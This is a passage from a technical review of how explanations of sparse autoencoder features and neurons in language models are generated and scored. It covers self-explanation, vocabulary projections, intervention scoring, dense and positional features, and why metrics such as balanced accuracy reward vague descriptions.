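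Each of these patterns would make a specific, plausible label but would fail on the other two corpora. The examined neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Pooling the text wouldn't necessarily produce a better label. The published examples for neuron 221 have about one obvious thing in common, which is that they contain proper names, and "sentences with proper names" is nearly as uninformative as "sentences with nouns".

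Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, or arbitrary combinations of neurons. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top snippets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons. A clear pattern in the top snippets for a neuron or direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to represent that pattern. The researchers' main explanation is that each corpus covers a narrow part of English, and BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to have similar activations and share a topic or form.

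This may affect SAE features less than BERT's neurons, because SAEs are meant to separate mixed patterns. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the corpus from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile raised the median detection score only from 0.74 to 0.76. But both corpora are large and varied, and a feature labelled from one could still behave differently in a narrow corpus such as legal contracts or chat logs.

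### Generic phrases without any snippets

An explainer can produce a generic phrase without seeing any snippets. In self-explanation, the model that contains the feature describes it directly. Kharlapenko and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X". In an early layer, they replaced the model's activations for "X" with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a number called the scale. The model then completed the definition as if the feature were a word.

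The model's definition of a feature depends heavily on the scale. If the scale is too small, the model gives a range of contradictory definitions, probably because the signal is too weak to detect. If the scale is too large, the definition becomes generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", which describes almost every noun phrase. The same feature may get a good definition at a scale in between.

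The best scale varies from feature to feature, so Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for ways to choose it automatically. One measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer. This entropy tends to rise at large scales, where the generic answers appear, and often has a local minimum between 30 and 50, close to the scale that gives the best explanation. A second measure is the similarity between the feature's direction and the model's activations at the end of the prompt. It is unreliable alone because it keeps rising after the answers have turned generic. Subtracting a weighted entropy from this similarity put the best scale among the top three candidates much more often than either measure alone.

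With a reasonable scale, self-explanation can compete with simple labels written from snippets. The team examined 100 features where a language model had judged that the self-explanation and Neuronpedia's label disagreed. By a strict standard, only the self-explanation was right for 20 features and only Neuronpedia's label for 21. By a more lenient standard, the counts were 33 and 9. GPT-3.5 wrote the Neuronpedia labels after seeing only a few top snippets, so they were a weak baseline.

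Self-explanation can also miss spelling patterns. For a feature active on words that begin with "Char", the model gave definitions that fit "charity" or "charming". When the researchers asked it to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it, the output partly reflected the spelling. Like self-explanation, *SAEVerbalizer* works from decoder directions instead of snippets.

### Fifty descriptions checked by hand

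Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often descriptions from Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released, go wrong. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and wrote their own description of each for comparison. An automatic description passed only if it covered most of the feature's activations, was brief, stayed accurate on edge cases and weak activations, had clear limits, and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output.

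Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed. Seven were too narrow or too broad, which the audit calls sensitivity problems. Another seven described the text that activates output features instead of the tokens those features promote. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of those three used 89 words to list days and times when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

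The audit doesn't give a rate for null descriptions, because it counts narrow and broad descriptions together and classes "short substrings" as a factual error. One team made all the judgements by hand, using its own criteria. Even if those judgements were all correct, with a sample of 50 the true failure rate for that SAE could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the sensitivity problems to giving explainers the strongest activations but no inactive texts, weaker activations or deliberately difficult cases. This explanation fits the belt and "Hates" examples, but they didn't measure how much each omission contributes.

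### Changing the prompt

Sampling snippets from the whole activation range has the most direct evidence of any remedy, but its average benefit is small. Practice still varies. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) otherwise follows Paulo and colleagues but shows its explainer only the strongest snippets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest snippets and five from each quarter of the range.

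Zhuo and colleagues combine the five strongest snippets with five random ones from the rest of the feature's activations. While building their pipeline, they had noticed that the strongest snippets were often nearly identical, which led the explainer to name a surface pattern instead of a more general function. The mix is a sensible compromise, since features like the food feature need the strong snippets and features like the "buff" feature need the others. But Zhuo and colleagues support it only with that observation and report no comparative scores.

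Their random snippets all activate the feature, so they don't provide the contrast missing from the travel example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses inactive texts, including some on which a similar feature is active, only to test finished descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could look up inactive texts while writing, but its scores were no better than Delphi's. The agent also had many other tools, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of contrast. None of these experiments tests the effect of only adding inactive texts to the explainer's prompt, even though that is the most direct way to address the first cause.

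Zhuo and colleagues' prompt also requires the explainer to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and allows it to reply "Uninterpretable" if the evidence shows no consistent pattern. The prompt bans phrases of the form "xxx-related", "xxx tokens" and "xxx words", and statements such as "activates on nouns". It recommends "European capitals" over "locations" and "sentence-ending punctuation" over "punctuation tokens".

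Zhuo and colleagues adopted these rules without measuring their effect on the labels. A ban on vague wording could do harm by itself, because an explainer that found no pattern would have to invent a specific one. Permission to abstain lets it give no description instead. The ban also restricts how a label is worded, not which tokens it fits. For example, the prompt prefers "scientific terminology" to "science-related", but the two might cover much the same text.

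An explainer that abstains can also miss a real pattern. Given the random sample for the food feature, it might reasonably have answered "Uninterpretable", even though the strongest snippets contained a clear pattern. That answer would still be more useful than a null description, because a pipeline can detect it automatically and retry with different snippets.

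## Features whose activating text shows no common pattern

A vague description such as "various function words and punctuation marks" may describe a feature's snippets correctly. EleutherAI found an example in layer 4 of Pythia, feature L4_12420, which belongs to the circuit that Marks and colleagues had traced for telling professors from nurses. The explainer, Llama 3 70B, listed prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks, and identified no common pattern in the tokens before them. Weak and noisy activations don't account for this result, because the explainer received only text on which the feature exceeded 70% of its maximum activation.

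The prompt also listed the ten tokens that the feature most promotes as the next word, all of which were forms of "she" or "her". With that list, the explainer revised its answer to pronouns for a female subject.

A feature that makes "she" more likely has to be active on the token before it, which is often a function word or a comma. In the invented sentence "The nurse had finished her shift, and", such a feature could be active on "and". We wouldn't expect it to be active on the "and" in "salt and pepper", where "she" is unlikely to come next. The snippets that activate the feature share a likely next word.

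One could describe the feature by its inputs as "places where a pronoun for a woman is likely to follow". Paulo and colleagues point out that an explainer rarely produces such a description because, to recognise those places, it has to approximate the model's computation up to that feature. A feature's effect on the output can be much simpler. For example, they found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but could find no simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6.

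A correct description of an output feature can also score badly. EleutherAI gives "this feature promotes gendered pronouns" as the true explanation of L4_12420, though the list supports something narrower, since "he" isn't on it. To use that description in a detection task, the scorer would have to judge whether Pythia, a much weaker model, would favour a gendered pronoun at each point in the text.

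### From a decoder direction to a list of tokens

The list of promoted tokens comes from the model's weights and requires no text. At the end of its computation, the model has a vector x for the current token. A matrix called the unembedding, W_U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by x gives each token a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. A feature with activation f and decoder direction d adds f·d to the vector, and the multiplication splits accordingly:

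W_U (x + f·d) = W_U x + f·(W_U d)

The product W_U d is the vocabulary projection. For each token, it gives the amount the feature adds to that token's logit per unit of activation.

For example, in an invented model whose vectors have only two numbers, if d is (0.2, 0.4) and the row for "she" is (2, 3), the projection for "she" is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6. If the row for "the" is (1, −0.5) and the row for "he" is (2, −3), their projections are 0 and −0.8. At an activation of 1, the feature does not change the logit of "the", multiplies the odds of "she" against "the" by e^1.6, or about five, and makes "he" less likely.

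Neuronpedia shows the tokens with the highest values in this list under "Positive Logits" and those with the lowest under "Negative Logits" (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). According to *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Delphi doesn't examine the positive logits, which would explain why output features in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit got descriptions of their input text.

Even a random direction has ten highest tokens, so a list of them is evidence of a pattern only if the tokens have something in common. They may share a meaning, as "she" and "her" do, or just a spelling, such as the same first letter. Ten variants of one word, with and without capitals or a leading space, are evidence for that word but not for a broader category. The sizes of the values also matter, because a feature that raises one token far above the rest has a more definite effect than one that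 raises thousands slightly.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, turned these judgements into three measurements: how similar the top ten tokens are in spelling, how similar the model's vectors for them are, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few of the top 100 tokens. About 24% of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three cut-offs. In layer 27 of the larger model, one feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes tokens that begin with "ex".

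The figure of a quarter depends largely on the cut-offs, which were the median of each measurement in a layer two thirds of the way through the model. With cut-offs at the 25th or 75th percentile, the share for Gemma 2 9B would have been 50% or 10% respectively. Llama 3 70B, which judged the top five tokens without knowing the classification, mostly agreed with it (Cohen's kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Llama was given only clear passes and clear failures, so its agreement is weak evidence that features near the cut-offs were classified correctly.

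Liu and Deng also checked the projection against the running model. They set a feature's activation to zero on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparison feature of similar size, active at the same position but without a coherent token list, changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. This is a weak baseline, since nothing linked the comparison feature to that token, but the result does confirm that the projection identifies a token the feature affects in practice.

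The projection covers only a feature's direct path to the output. Later layers also use what the feature adds and can transform it, so the token list tends to be less informative for features in early layers. In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed Liu and Deng's test on promoted tokens, compared with over half in the last layer.

For a feature in an early layer, multiplying the encoder's weights by the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors gives a list of tokens that tend to activate the feature. Many features in Llama's early layers have a coherent list, but almost none do after the first third of the model. A feature with no visible effect on the output may therefore still have a clear input pattern in its weights.

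### Descriptions from inputs, outputs or both

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such token lists lead to better descriptions. VocabProj gives an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens of the feature's vocabulary projection. TokenChange instead measures the feature's effect while the model runs. It runs the model on 32 random snippets of 32 tokens each, then runs it on them again with the feature fixed at a high activation. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most. The researchers compared both methods with MaxAct, the usual method, which describes a feature from its activating snippets.

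The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers had the model under study continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they amplified or suppressed the feature, and did the same with two random features. A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

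For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test for 49.2% of features, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. The order reversed on the input test, though the gap could be small. On that test, an explainer given both token lists but no snippets passed for 53.1% of these features, 3.5 points behind MaxAct. The gap was wider for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where MaxAct passed for 85.6%, TokenChange for 74% and VocabProj for 71.2%.

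Combining the evidence worked best overall. When the explainer had the snippets and either token list, the pass rate on the input test rose to 67% for the Gemma features. Across both tests, the best combinations for Gemma beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. The one exception was a more compute-intensive version of MaxAct, which led on the input test for Llama neurons with 89.8%. It writes several descriptions of a neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

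The text that activates a feature and the effect of amplifying it can supply different parts of one description. One feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. A reader would need both facts to arrive at "trade war" or "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

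Length may explain some of the gain. The researchers suspect that a longer description makes it more likely that at least one of the five sentences contains an activating token, which can be enough to pass the input test. When they had a language model summarise the separate descriptions into one, the summary did worse on every comparison, as one would expect if it replaced two specific statements with a category broad enough for both.

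Adding output evidence doesn't guarantee a specific description. For one of the features with unrelated descriptions, MaxAct produced "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts", and VocabProj produced a phrase about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation "in various contexts". The hand comparison included only descriptions that had passed the tests, so descriptions this vague can pass them.

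Token lists also take little computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every feed-forward feature of Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less computation with VocabProj than with MaxAct, and about 390 times less with TokenChange. Token lists also work for features that have no snippets. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that Neuronpedia lists as never active, wrote prompts from their token lists, and activated 576 of them. In 423 cases, the marker that opens a text followed by a single token from the list was enough. Such a prompt is very unlike ordinary writing, so it shows that the feature can be active but not when the model would use it.

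### Scoring a description by what the feature changes

A description of an output feature needs a test other than predicting where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues call theirs intervention scoring. They start with prompts that end at the first token on which the feature is active. The explainer receives ten of these prompts, each with the next-token probabilities that rise most when the researchers increase the feature's activation. It then describes the feature in a short phrase, such as "numbers". The model continues each of 30 other prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation increased, writing up to eight tokens each time.

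The scorer reads each passage, followed by the statement that it contains "an amplified amount of" something, and computes the probability that the description comes next. If z is the description, the score is

S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If "reputation" had a probability of 0.002 after the normal text and 0.01 after the changed text, that pair would contribute log 5, or about 1.6, to its score. A phrase like "various words" would be about equally likely after both, so it would score close to zero. The normal text provides a contrast that an explainer doesn't have when it sees only activating snippets.

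A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare features at equal strength, adjusting the increase in each feature's activation until the model's next-token probabilities differ from normal by a set KL divergence.

Two baselines tested whether the score measures something about the features. One was an SAE with random weights and 131,072 features. If the explainer could write a plausible description of the effects of any direction, random features would score as well as trained ones. The other baseline shuffled the descriptions among the trained features. If the descriptions were general enough to fit any altered text, shuffling would not change the scores. The trained features with their own descriptions scored higher than both baselines, especially at stronger interventions.

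Intervention scores were highest in later layers, while random features had uninterpretable effects even there. In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, which fits the idea that some features with poor input descriptions are output features. But the correlation is weak, so a low fuzzing score alone doesn't identify an output feature.

### Position in the text

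Some features depend on a token's position in the document. A feature that is active on the first ten tokens of every document would produce snippets with no common word or topic. The explainer couldn't identify the pattern, because a typical pipeline gives it 32-token snippets without their positions in the document. Promoted tokens are unlikely to help, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues list positional features among those their methods may struggle to describe.

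One can check whether a feature depends on token position by recording how often it is active at each position and computing the mutual information between position and activity. For 100-token documents and a feature active on exactly the first ten tokens, the uncertainty about activity is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. Knowing the position removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 0.47 bits. For a feature unrelated to position, the mutual information is zero. EleutherAI applied this check to GPT-2 and found positional features mostly in early layers. They made up less than 0.1% of the features in every layer.

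A feature can also follow position within a sentence or paragraph. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, ran 5,000 texts through Gemma 2 2B and measured the rank correlation between each feature's value and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. This correlation is 1 if the value always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. They counted a feature as positional if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Features that follow position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that follow distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model.

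### Features active on much of the text

Dense features, which Sun and colleagues define as those with a firing rate above 0.1, are especially likely to get a null description because their snippets contain a bit of everything. To test whether such features are a side effect of training the SAE, the researchers removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features, whereas removing the same number of other features made little difference. The density therefore seems to come from the model.

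Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents the two ends of one scale. Text that activates one feature could therefore give the explainer a useful contrast when it describes the other. In layer 2, for example, one feature is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and its opposite is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". On its own, "proper nouns and function words" would look like a typical null description, but comparing the two features' text shows that it describes a real division.

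Sun and colleagues used part-of-speech tags to check for a pattern directly. They grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words" and tested how well belonging to this group predicts whether a feature is active on a token. Because the predictor is yes-or-no, the score is the average of the share of active tokens that are in the group and the share of inactive tokens that are outside it. Many dense features in early layers scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

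If both shares were 0.8 and the firing rate were 0.3, the description "nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs" would have a precision of 0.63 and a lift of 2.1. That lift would be nearly useless for a feature with a firing rate of 0.01, but at a firing rate of 0.3 the maximum possible lift is only 3.3. The same list of word classes can therefore be a fair description of a dense feature even if it would be null for a rare one.

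Other dense features have a clear pattern within each document but none across documents. In layer 12, one feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino, while its opposite was active on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, the first feature was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. A description broad enough to cover both a casino and healthcare would be useless in either document.

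Sun and colleagues think that these features may indicate which of the current text's main ideas is under discussion. They amplified one feature in a pair at a time and asked a language model which topic the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded most reliably, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when it compared the continuation with activating examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when the examples came from other texts. The researchers can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. A pipeline that takes one snippet per document would miss the pattern, so the practical check is to collect several activating and inactive passages from the same document and see whether they divide by topic.

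The last layers contain dense features that are easier to describe. Sun and colleagues looked for features where at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same letter. They found 114 in layer 25, including 21 dense ones. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens start with R. Its activating text would look arbitrary, since almost any word can precede one that starts with R.

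### Roles that no list of tokens shows

A feature can affect the model's predictions without favouring any particular word. Some directions in the unembedding matrix barely influence which token comes next. Sun and colleagues looked for features whose encoder weights lie substantially along the ten weakest of these directions. In layer 25, such features account for 40% of dense features. Their activating text is hard to interpret, and the tokens they promote are mostly ones that rarely appeared in training.

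Some of these features affect how certain the model is. Before the unembedding, the model rescales its vector to a standard length. A large component in a direction that hardly affects the output makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the other components. This moves the logits closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these features, the model's predictions became more certain, and the change was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. "Makes the model less certain of the next token" would be a clear and testable description, but it would not be apparent from snippets or a token list.

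Features can also direct attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes the current one. An attention layer has several heads, each of which compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier ones. Liu and Deng multiplied features' decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights to find features that direct a head towards a few specific other features, and features that draw attention from many tokens. They compared the effect of removing each feature on the head's attention pattern with the effect of removing a comparison feature of similar size. The median ratios between the two effects ranged from 43 to over 2,000 for the first type and from 9 to 37 for the second. These features may also have a clear token pattern, so the check may add to an existing description rather than replace it.

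### Several unrelated triggers

If a feature activates on both chess notation and recipes, the simplest solution is to describe it in two parts. If 45 of 100 activations are in chess notation and 45 are in recipes, "chess notation" has a recall of 0.45, and "chess notation or recipes" has a recall of 0.90. A reader can check the precision of each part separately.

EleutherAI has a two-step check for features that respond to individual tokens. It first selects features with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then puts each of those tokens into a sequence with 19 random ones and records whether the feature is still active. If it nearly always is, the context doesn't matter, and the list of tokens is a good description. "Active on 'bank', 'Tuesday' and 'ful'" may look odd, but it is testable, whereas "nouns and parts of words" would be uninformative. A substantial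 share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this check.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) presents WeightLens, a method that describes such context-independent features using only the weights of the model and its transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to imitate what a layer does. Its descriptions of these features are at least as good as those written from activations. For features that do depend on context, the paper's other method, CircuitLens, analyses the circuits behind the activations. This analysis could help separate triggers, because two snippets that activate a feature through different earlier features probably belong to different patterns, even if their wording is similar.

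### Clear when strong, mixed when weak

The food feature's strongest activations had an obvious pattern, but a random sample had none. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature represents, particularly in smaller SAEs. One way to detect this is to write a description from the strongest snippets and score it separately on each tenth of the activation range. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, such descriptions became less accurate towards the weaker tenths.

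A decline may mean that the weak activations are noise, or that they follow a wider pattern, as with the "buff" feature. To tell which, the explainer can write a second description from weak snippets only. If this description predicts other weak activations better than chance, the pattern is wider than the strongest snippets suggested. If it doesn't, the label should include its limits, for instance "food, when strongly active". Since most activations are weak, such a label will have low recall over the whole range, and a reader who isn't told about the limit will misinterpret most of the places where the feature is active.

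### When to leave a feature without a description

A feature should go without a description when neither its inputs nor its effects show a pattern. Its inputs show none when strongly activating snippets, separate groups of snippets, position and word class have all failed to predict where it is active. (A statistical test is needed to tell whether the activating text differs from other text at all.) Its effects show none when the tokens it promotes and suppresses have nothing in common and descriptions of its effects score no better than shuffled ones.

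If only the activating text or only the promoted tokens show a pattern, the description should cover only the one that does. For L4_12420, "promotes 'she' and 'her'" is enough. Adding "active on function words and punctuation" would make the label longer and bring back the null description of the activating text.

An empty label should come with a record of the checks, the corpus and the number of activations. The corpus may have had too little suitable text, and the record lets a later pipeline try again with different text.

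Some features may never get a description. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features they studied. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Others may be arbitrary axes within a group of directions that the model uses, in which case the group could have a describable role even though no single feature in it does.

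## How scores let vague descriptions pass, and which test texts stop them

A pipeline can leave a feature without a description only if its scores show that the proposed description is worthless. The scores' ability to show this depends on which texts the scorer is tested on and how its answers are turned into a number.

### What the scorer sees and answers

In detection, the scorer reads the description and a few whole, unmarked snippets, and predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI draws five activating snippets from each tenth of the feature's activation range, 50 in all, and adds 20 random snippets on which the feature is inactive. The scorer gets them in mixed batches of five.

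In fuzzing, every snippet activates the feature, and the scorer classifies each snippet by whether the right tokens are marked. EleutherAI takes seven snippets from each tenth of the range. It marks the tokens on which the feature is active in five of them, and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. This again gives 50 snippets where the right answer is yes and 20 where it is no.

For both tasks, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy:

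balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" items accepted + share of "no" items rejected)

In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions sᵢ and the real activations aᵢ, where ā and s̄ are the averages:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

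Simulation requires the most detail and costs the most. In EleutherAI's tests, five snippets took about 24,000 prompt tokens, compared with fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing. At the July 2024 prices of GPT-4o mini, simulation cost $4,700 per million features, while detection and fuzzing cost $125 each. The cheaper tasks are reasonable but imperfect substitutes, since their average score had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score.

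### What a null description earns

The description "various tokens including articles, conjunctions and nouns" fits nearly every 32-token snippet, so a scorer that applies it literally marks all 70 snippets in the detection task as matches. It accepts all 50 activating snippets, for a recall of 1, but rejects none of the other 20. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as chance.

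Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 50/70, or 71%. The F1 score, another common measure, is even more flattering. It combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Answering yes for every snippet gives a precision of 50/70 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.83. Precision and F1 are high only because most of the test snippets activate the feature. In unselected text, a rare SAE feature might be active on one snippet in 2,000. Answering yes every time would then give an accuracy of 0.05% and an F1 of 0.001.

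A scorer might also guess when given a vague description. If it marks a random 60% of snippets as matches, it accepts 60% of the activating ones and rejects 40% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is still 0.5.

Simulation also gives null descriptions low scores. For the invented recipe feature, suppose the scorer predicts 1 for every token that fits the description and 0 for the rest, and the feature's activations are also 0 or 1. Over the 10,000 sampled tokens, "articles, conjunctions and nouns" gets a correlation of 0.04, "food and cooking" gets 0.44 and "recipe instructions" gets 0.73.

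Balanced accuracy therefore correctly gives a completely uninformative description 0.5, the chance score, but it overrates descriptions that are only slightly better. Suppose a description fits every activating snippet and a share q of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 1 − q/2. If the feature is very rare, the description's lift is about 1/q.

| Share of inactive snippets that fit (q) | Balanced accuracy | Lift |
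|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 100 |

A description that fits half of all text would score 0.75, about the same as the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for Gemma 2 9B. The typical description may be more specific than that, because a scorer's mistakes and missed activations also lower the score. So a reader can't tell from a score of 0.75 alone whether the description is specific and the scorer made mistakes, or the description fits half of all text and the scorer applied it perfectly.

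The table also shows that better descriptions differ little in score. Increasing the lift from 10 to 100 raises the score by only 0.045. A test with 20 inactive snippets can't measure such a difference reliably, because a description that fits one in ten inactive snippets has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of fitting none of the 20 and getting a perfect score.

### Why "stop" gets a perfect score

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) discusses a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" got a high score under OpenAI's simulation method, although it omits the preceding "don't" or "can't". Gao and colleagues attribute the high score to the method's disproportionate dependence on recall.

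In an invented example, suppose a feature is active on exactly those snippets where "don't" or "can't" comes before "stop". If one snippet in 200 contains "stop", and a tenth of those fit this pattern, the feature is active on one snippet in 2,000. The description "stop" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Its lift of 200 is far from null, but the feature would be inactive on nine out of ten snippets that fit the description.

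In the detection task, the scorer accepts all 50 activating snippets because they all contain "stop". It makes a mistake only if one of the 20 random snippets also contains "stop", and about nine times out of ten none of them does. The broad description therefore usually gets a balanced accuracy of 1, the same as the correct description. The test does penalise a description that is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'". If 30 of the 50 activating snippets contain "don't stop" and the other 20 contain "can't stop", the narrow description's recall is 0.6 and its balanced accuracy is 0.8.

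Fuzzing doesn't expose the error either. In its wrongly marked snippets, the brackets are around some other word, such as "the" or "music", so a scorer told only "stop" can reject them all. To show that the description is too broad, the test would need a snippet where "stop" is marked but the feature is inactive, and fuzzing uses only snippets that activate the feature.

Simulation could in principle expose the vague description, but OpenAI's version takes half of its test texts from those that activate the feature most strongly and half at random. If 25 snippets contain "don't stop" or "can't stop" and 25 random ones contain no "stop", the description predicts every snippet correctly and the correlation is 1. On 100,000 unselected snippets, treating each as a single yes-or-no item, the correlation would be 0.32. With this kind of sampling, a rule that ignores the description can also outscore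 GPT-4's simulator on OpenAI's data, as Chen (2026) shows in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

Unselected text would solve the problem, but it would take about 100,000 snippets to find 50 that activate this feature. Scoring them at EleutherAI's 2024 prices would cost about $2.50 per feature by detection and $94 by simulation. Even detection would cost about $330,000 for one SAE with 131,000 features. Gao and colleagues also found it too expensive to measure precision with GPT-4 as the simulator.

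They instead tried descriptions that take much less computation to produce, using an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. It describes a feature by short sequences of tokens, some of which can be wildcards. For each activating text, the method finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at no less than half its original strength, then replaces the remaining tokens one by one to see which can vary. A program can search any amount of text for these patterns without a language model, so it can measure precision and recall directly. One published example had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. The method can express a pattern like "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" well, but it cannot express a concept like "food".

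Gao and colleagues expect the bias towards recall to get worse with larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific. Random texts are less likely to come close to matching a narrower pattern.

### Which metrics penalise a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics by damaging correct descriptions and checking whether the score fell. They represented each description as a list of labels marking which inputs it fits. In their Missing Labels Test, they removed about half of the positive labels at random, which is like narrowing "pet" to "dog". In the Extra Labels Test, they added positive labels to other inputs at random until the number of positive labels had about doubled, which is like broadening "pet" to "animal".

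A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This had to hold for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled | Result |
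|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fails |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% | fails |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |

Recall, precision, balanced accuracy, F1 and IoU need yes-or-no answers, while correlation, cosine similarity, AUC and AUPRC can also use graded predictions. AUC is the probability that a random active item gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over the range of recall covered by lowering the threshold for a yes. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages.

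Balanced accuracy fails to catch overly broad descriptions because most features are rare. Suppose a description perfectly matches a feature with firing rate p, and is then broadened to fit twice as many items. The extra items are a share p / (1 − p) of all inactive items, so balanced accuracy falls by half of that. The drop is about 0.005 at a firing rate of 1% and 0.00025 at one in 2,000, where it is too small to count in the test. In both cases precision falls to 0.5, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU from 1 to 0.5. AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, because both measure false positives against the very large number of inactive items instead of the number of items that fit the description.

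On 100,000 unselected snippets, the description "stop" would score 0.998 on balanced accuracy but only 0.18 on F1 and 0.10 on IoU. Collecting more random text would therefore not be enough if the pipeline still reported balanced accuracy.

The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of metric. Correlation passes both tests on uniformly sampled inputs but fails when half of the inputs come from the strongest activations and half are random. Oversampling strong activations makes the score behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why an earlier team found fairly low F1 scores for neuron descriptions that had scored very highly under OpenAI's method. The other metrics that passed also depend on the texts. In the detection task with 50 activating and 20 random snippets, a description that fits everything gets an F1 of 0.83, while "'stop' after 'don't'" gets 0.75.

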